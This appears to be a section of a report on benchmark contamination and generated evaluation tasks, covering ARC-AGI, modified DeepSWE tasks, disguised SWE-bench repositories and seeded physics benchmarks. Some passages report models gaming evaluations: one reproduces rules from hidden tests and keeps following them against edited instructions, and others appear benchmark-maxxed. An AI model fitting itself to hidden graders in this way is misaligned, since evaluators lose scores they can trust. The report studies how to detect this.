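Hidden tests written by hand are small, so their scores are imprecise. If each task counts as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for the 2024 winning score, 8 for 2025 and 5 for 2026. NVARC beat the runner-up in 2025 by 7.5 points, or about nine tasks out of 120. The organizers would need about 2,400 tasks to reduce the margin of error to 2 points for a system that solves half of them. A generator like re-ARC couldn't supply these tasks by making new grids for existing rules, because examples of the same rule don't count as independent tasks.

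Checking the tasks is also expensive. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the organizers considered a game only if at least two of the ten completed it. 486 people tested 414 candidate games. Testers earned at least $115 per session, so one session per person would have cost about $56,000, not counting bonuses or the work of designing the games.

The test depends on keeping its tasks secret, but each reported score reveals a little about them. Four competitions used the same 100 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and reported about 10,000 scores. A team that submits ten equally good versions of its system and keeps the highest-scoring one has selected partly for luck on those tasks, even though it never sees them. Using separate sets for interim and final scores prevents this but requires twice as many tasks.

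The organizers have to keep replacing the test. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. *GIFARC* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3-preview, which scored 75% to 87%, as the first effective solution. Entrants passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 about 20 months after its release, and a model nearly completed ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games within six months of that test's release. The organizers are already planning a successor.

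### What a generator would need

To answer Chollet, a generator would have to invent new rules instead of new examples of old ones. The ARC-AGI-3 studio has a test for this that a computer could run. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. Two printer problems from the same template fail this test because the program for one also solves the other.

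The threshold is lenient, though. Suppose two games each need a 100-line solution and share 90 of the lines. A joint program would need 110 lines instead of 200, which is 45% shorter, so the pair passes. An automatic generator would need a stricter limit, since it could produce thousands of such near-copies.

The generator would also have to keep changing. Chollet proposes a "teacher" program that keeps learning and sets each "student" system tasks that are new and challenging but solvable. He wants it to draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, so that the variety of tasks isn't limited by what the program's author wrote. Training a generator to hit a target difficulty can reduce variety, as when PROPEL's code puzzles came to be mostly about sorting and order. A teacher that adapts to each student also gives every model a different test, which makes scores hard to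 compare.

Evaluators could also measure how much practice a model needs during the test. Chollet suggested letting a solver request new examples of a task and get feedback until it answers reliably, and scoring it higher if it needs less feedback. *Continual-ARC* (2026) does something similar in one of its three tracks, using re-ARC to supply fresh examples. This measures learning more directly than a single answer does, but only if the rule is new to the model. The rules in that track come from ARC's public training tasks, so a model that has already practiced them may need little feedback.

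A generator that could invent endless new rules would also be an excellent source of training data, so evaluators would have to keep it private or have it draw on material created after the model was trained. They would also need people to try a sample of its tasks, since a rule can be new only because nobody could work it out.

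## Coding and science agents: modified repositories and seeded tasks

Agents edit files and run programs for minutes or hours, so each task requires a whole working environment, whereas a word problem or grid puzzle requires only a question and its answer. Most evaluators who want fresh environments modify existing ones instead of generating them from scratch. If a model then scores lower, they have to find out whether it had memorized the original or the change made the task harder.

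### What has to change together

One common starting point is DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 programming tasks in 91 active open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the projects' public history doesn't contain them. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, each task includes an instruction for the agent, a recipe for building the environment, and a file of settings such as the project and its exact version. A verifier that the agent never sees checks the finished work. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the solutions change an average of 730 lines in about seven files, compared with 13 lines in about one file for SWE-bench Verified.

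Suppose a task asks for a feature that saves reports to disk, and an evaluator adds the rule that all filenames must be lowercase. The evaluator then has to update the reference solution to produce lowercase names and the verifier to check for them. Other code in the project, including its tests, may still rely on the old names. If the evaluator overlooks one of these places, a correct solution fails. In the printer template, by contrast, the formula A × B − C updates the answer automatically.

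Evaluators can catch some of these mistakes by running the verifier before giving the task to any model. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of rebuilt workplace tasks for agents, accepts a task only if the untouched files earn at most 0.3 out of 1 and a reference solution earns full marks. This rules out tasks that are already solved or that nobody can solve, but the verifier can still reject a valid solution its author didn't think of.

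An easier method is to start from something that works and break it. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of SWE-smith in *FrontierCS 2*, which inserts bugs into a project so that its existing tests fail. The undamaged code serves as the solution and the tests as the verifier, so neither has to be written, but every task is a repair.

### MaxxBench

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo reported that many agents' scores dropped sharply. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

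The models attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice. If every attempt counts as independent, the margin of error on each drop is about 8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain either drop. Qin and colleagues suggest the models are overfitted to the benchmark. They distinguish this from a leak of the test, because a developer can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar tasks.

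The scores could also have dropped because the modified tasks are harder. DeepSeek's score on the modified tasks is 82% of its score on the originals, and Kimi's is 81%. If each change adds one requirement, and both models miss it nearly one time in five regardless of their training, that would explain both drops without any memorization. That miss rate would be high for a requirement such as lowercase filenames, but plausible for a change to the starting code. Mistakes in the new tests would also lower both models' scores.

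The drops could also understate the effect of memorization. A modified task may share most of its 730-line solution with the original, so a model that had memorized the original could reuse nearly all of it, which would inflate its score on the modified task too.

The best control would be a model that can't have seen DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, used a copy of DeepSWE dated June 1, 2026, shortly after the benchmark's version 1.0 release. Claude Opus 4.6 was already in use in March. If older models like it also lose about 15 points, the modified tasks are harder. A much smaller loss would suggest that the newer models were familiar with the originals. As with CoEval, the comparison works best between models of similar strength.

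Another control would be to write some new tasks, keep them private and modify them in the same ways. Each model would be equally unfamiliar with both versions, so any drop in score would measure the added difficulty. Existing results could also help estimate that difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page gives task-by-task results for 68 test-takers and a statistical model of each task's difficulty. An evaluator could run several older models on the modified tasks to place those tasks on the same scale and see which changes made them harder.

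### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

Some models' outputs have shown more directly that the models were familiar with a test. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its output included rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule. Qin and colleagues repeated the probe with an automatic judge and found likely hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks and in K3's on 1 of 63.

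Some of these matches could be good guesses. For example, one task asks for a chorale in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check the ranges of the four voices, which a model might know from music textbooks. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because guessing doesn't explain why a model would stick to a rule that the task contradicts. They also avoid the difficulty problem in MaxxBench, because they rely on what the model wrote and did rather than on a lower score.

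Frequent mentions of a grader are weaker evidence of a leak. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that K3 kept referring to a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there was none. Training on many automatically graded tasks could cause this behavior even if none of them came from a benchmark.

### SWE-bench with unfamiliar names

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) studied memorization on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had already found that leading models could sometimes recite the benchmark's original fixes. The researchers first revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without access to the project's files, and people judged whether the model had named something it hadn't been told. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the fix or the tests. The 65% includes cases where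 a model only named an affected file, which someone who knows the project well might work out from the report.

The team then changed how each project looked without changing what it did. A seed fixes the details, so each task has many possible versions. There are four kinds of change:

- **Report:** a language model rewords the bug report.
- **Names:** new names replace the project's own names for files, functions and other parts. For example, *QuerySet* in the web framework Django might become *LedgerSuite*.
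- **Order:** functions and other definitions appear in a different order within a file.
- **Code:** a model rewrites the code near the bug so that it works the same way, bug included.

The agent sees and types only the new names, and a translator between it and the real project converts its commands back to the original names. For the last two changes, the team kept a version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also checked 100 examples of each kind.

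| Version of the tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Reworded report | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| New order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. New names had the largest effect. Rewording the report made almost no difference, as in several of the earlier experiments with paraphrases.

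The lower scores have at least three possible explanations. A model may have memorized the fix and be unable to find where it belongs. It may know Django well without having memorized any particular fix. Or the new names may be less informative, since a programmer can infer more about the code from *QuerySet* than from *LedgerSuite*. Only the first is contamination in the usual sense. A model's knowledge of Django is useful to Django developers, but it inflates a score that readers take as a measure of programming in general. Of the 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled in *SWE-Touch*, 101 came from Django.

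Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes themselves make tasks harder by applying all four to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the changes, so the team concluded that the changes don't add difficulty.

That control is weak by itself because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the changes. A similar drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The team also ran the control on only one model.

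The number of actions is better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes increased GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76%, mostly because it did more to navigate the repository. On the newer tasks, the increase was only 8%. If the new names were just less informative, they should have slowed the model down on both sets. The difference suggests that the model relied on familiarity with the older projects, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorized their fixes. Testing it on new bug reports from the same projects would help distinguish the two, because a model could know the project but not the fix.

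Extra steps may also have lowered some scores directly, because each agent could take at most 250 actions. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones to reach the same fix. A slightly longer search would have failed. Evaluators could check this by raising the limit and seeing whether the drop in scores shrinks.

### PARAMETR-Bench: data and grading from one seed

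PARAMETR-Bench generates the contents of the environment instead of disguising an existing one. Its developer, an experimental particle physicist, took the idea from simulations of particle collisions, in which researchers draw many random events from a known distribution. The framework has four physics tasks, including reconstructing a particle's mass from detector data. A seed and a difficulty level determine the correct results and the tables, images and text files that the agent receives.

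Such a task is hard to grade because the agent has to get many intermediate results right, and they differ for every seed. PARAMETR-Bench solves this with templates for the grading criteria, which it calls metarubrics. One template asks whether the model found that a certain galaxy has a certain redshift, a measure of how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. The generator knows the true values and fills in the slots:

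| Slot | Value for one galaxy |
|---|---|
| Galaxy | GID075008 |
| True redshift | 0.02978 |
| Accepted range | 0.02928 to 0.03028 |

A language model then marks each criterion as met or not met. The data and the grading stay consistent because both come from the same stored values. But if the generator calculates those values wrongly, every instance will contain the same error, and a person who checks the criteria against the generator's answers won't notice it.

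The developer tested four models in May 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each ran four tasks on four published seeds and four private ones, making 16 instances per set, which together contain about 1,900 grading criteria. The criteria are far from independent, since an agent that misreads an image early on may fail many later ones, so the scores are only about as precise as 16 instances allow. In a trial run with one seed, Gemini scored 74% with a limit of 10 turns and 65% with a limit of 15, a difference probably due to chance.

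In a check of the difficulty levels with two models and two seeds, both models scored lowest on the hard level but, unexpectedly, higher on the medium level than on the easy one. With so few seeds, this could be chance. The developer also points out that harder levels have more data, so a single mistake takes away less credit. An agent loses a third of the credit for a step if it misreads one galaxy out of three, but only a thirtieth if it misreads one out of 30. This would explain the higher medium scores if agents make about the same number of mistakes however much data they have. If they misread a fixed share of galaxies, the average score wouldn't change.

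One seed exposed a flaw in a task. Agents were supposed to read the layout of a particle detector from an image, but Gemini worked out the layout from the data without opening the image. This would rarely work in a real experiment, but the task states a simplification that makes it possible. Gemini's method was legitimate, and the developer hadn't thought of it. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have credited Gemini with reading the image. The same shortcut probably works for every seed, so generating more instances wouldn't remove it.

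### A leak on purpose

The developer is keeping the private seeds for an experiment that will take at least a year. It has published the other four seeds with all their data and answers, hoping that web crawlers will copy them into the training data of future models. The experiment will measure the gap between a later model's scores on the published and private seeds.

The design has an advantage over most comparisons of old and new problems because both sets come from the same generator with the same settings, so neither should be harder on average. With only four seeds each, one set may still be harder by chance, but the models tested in May provide a baseline. The difference between their scores on the two sets can't come from this leak, so evaluators can subtract it from the difference for a later model.

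The sample is probably too small to detect a modest leak. Suppose that a model's scores on different instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points. The gap between two sets of 16 then has a standard error of

20 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 7 points,

so only a gap above about 14 points would stand out. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 123 instances per set, or 31 seeds for each task. The generator could produce them at once, but someone would have to pay for the agents' runs and the grading.

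The experiment can detect only memorized instances, not template leakage. Because the generator's code is public, a developer who trained a model on thousands of other seeds could include the private ones by accident. For example, training on every seed up to 1,000 would include them if they are small numbers like the published seeds, which run from 10 to 13. Picking the private seeds from billions of possible numbers makes this overlap less likely.

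### Known flaws and hidden inputs

Tests for dangerous abilities have the same measurement problems. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* includes security tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and analyzing malware. The benchmark isn't procedurally generated, and some of its tasks use flaws that are already on the public list of known vulnerabilities. The instructions were rewritten so that nobody can find them by searching the web, but the paper acknowledges that models may have read public analyses of the flaws. A model that recalls such an analysis gets the same score as one that finds the flaw by reading the code, so the benchmark can't show how well a model would find an unknown flaw. Rewording the instructions doesn't solve this, for the same reason that rewording didn't help in Singh's experiment with private facts.

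A script grades the security tasks, which makes the results easier to repeat than those of a language-model judge. But untouched files can score up to 0.3, so an agent that earns 0.3 may have done a third of the work or none of it. Evaluators should therefore report what an agent that does nothing would score.

Mang and colleagues use seeds for a different purpose, which is to prevent an agent from succeeding with code that fits only the inputs used to score its practice attempts. They take a computer science paper and its published code, delete the part that contains the paper's main contribution, and ask the agent to write a better replacement. The agent has five hours and gets a score for every attempt it submits. The final score comes from separate tests with new seeds, queries or other inputs.

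The new inputs don't remove the original code from the model's training data. The benchmark partly compensates by setting demanding targets. In one task, which speeds up video generation, the agent's program must run in at most 96% of the original's time while keeping nearly the same image quality. A model that reproduced the published code would only match the original and fail. Remembering the code could still help, and a model also trained on later papers might know how to improve it.

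Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 12 agents, passed 58% of the 48 tasks. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent tried each task once, so the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 percentage points.

### Cost, realism and coverage

Environment tasks take more time to write and check than text problems, and more compute to run. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers who wrote the tasks for its coding benchmark each spent more than 40 hours per task. At that rate, a benchmark the size of DeepSWE would take over 4,500 hours. When run on SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash read about a million tokens for each original task and 3.7 million for each disguised one.

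The table compares the main approaches with templated text problems.

| Approach | Cost of one more instance | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text template | Almost nothing | Low | As wide as the set of templates |
| Disguised project | Some checking, then a longer run | Real bugs, artificial names | The same bugs as before |
| Changed requirement | A new solution and new tests | High | The same projects, somewhat different work |
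| Seeded scientific data | Almost nothing to generate, but a full agent run | Simulated data, realistic methods | Only analyses with a known answer |
| Research code with a part deleted | Finding a suitable paper, then hours of computing | High | Only work that has been published with code |
| Private company code | A license and expert work | Very high | Few tasks |

Seeded data suits tasks that an author can describe with a few parameters, such as the amount of noise or the number of particles. PARAMETR-Bench's developer notes that it works less well for other parts of science, such as choosing the next experiment or noticing a wrong assumption. A generator has to store a correct answer for each task, and these tasks often don't have one.

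Private code avoids both the artificial names and the public history. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code licensed from companies, using problems the companies' own engineers work on. Eight agents tried each of only ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 scored attempts. The best agent succeeded in 38.8% of its 80 attempts. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6, as in the earlier GSM-Symbolic example, those 80 attempts provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 24 percentage points. Outsiders also can't inspect the code to see whether the tasks are fair.

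Evaluators can also pay for a completely new set of tasks, but then they can't compare scores with those from the old set. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version in October.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
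| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |

The models were within 8 points of each other on the old version and are nearly 22 points apart on the new one. A large drop in a model's score may not indicate contamination, because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average, and the grading is stricter. Larger tasks could separate strong agents from weaker ones even if no model had seen the old version. Cognition could estimate the effect of size by including some new tasks as small as the old ones and graded in the old way.
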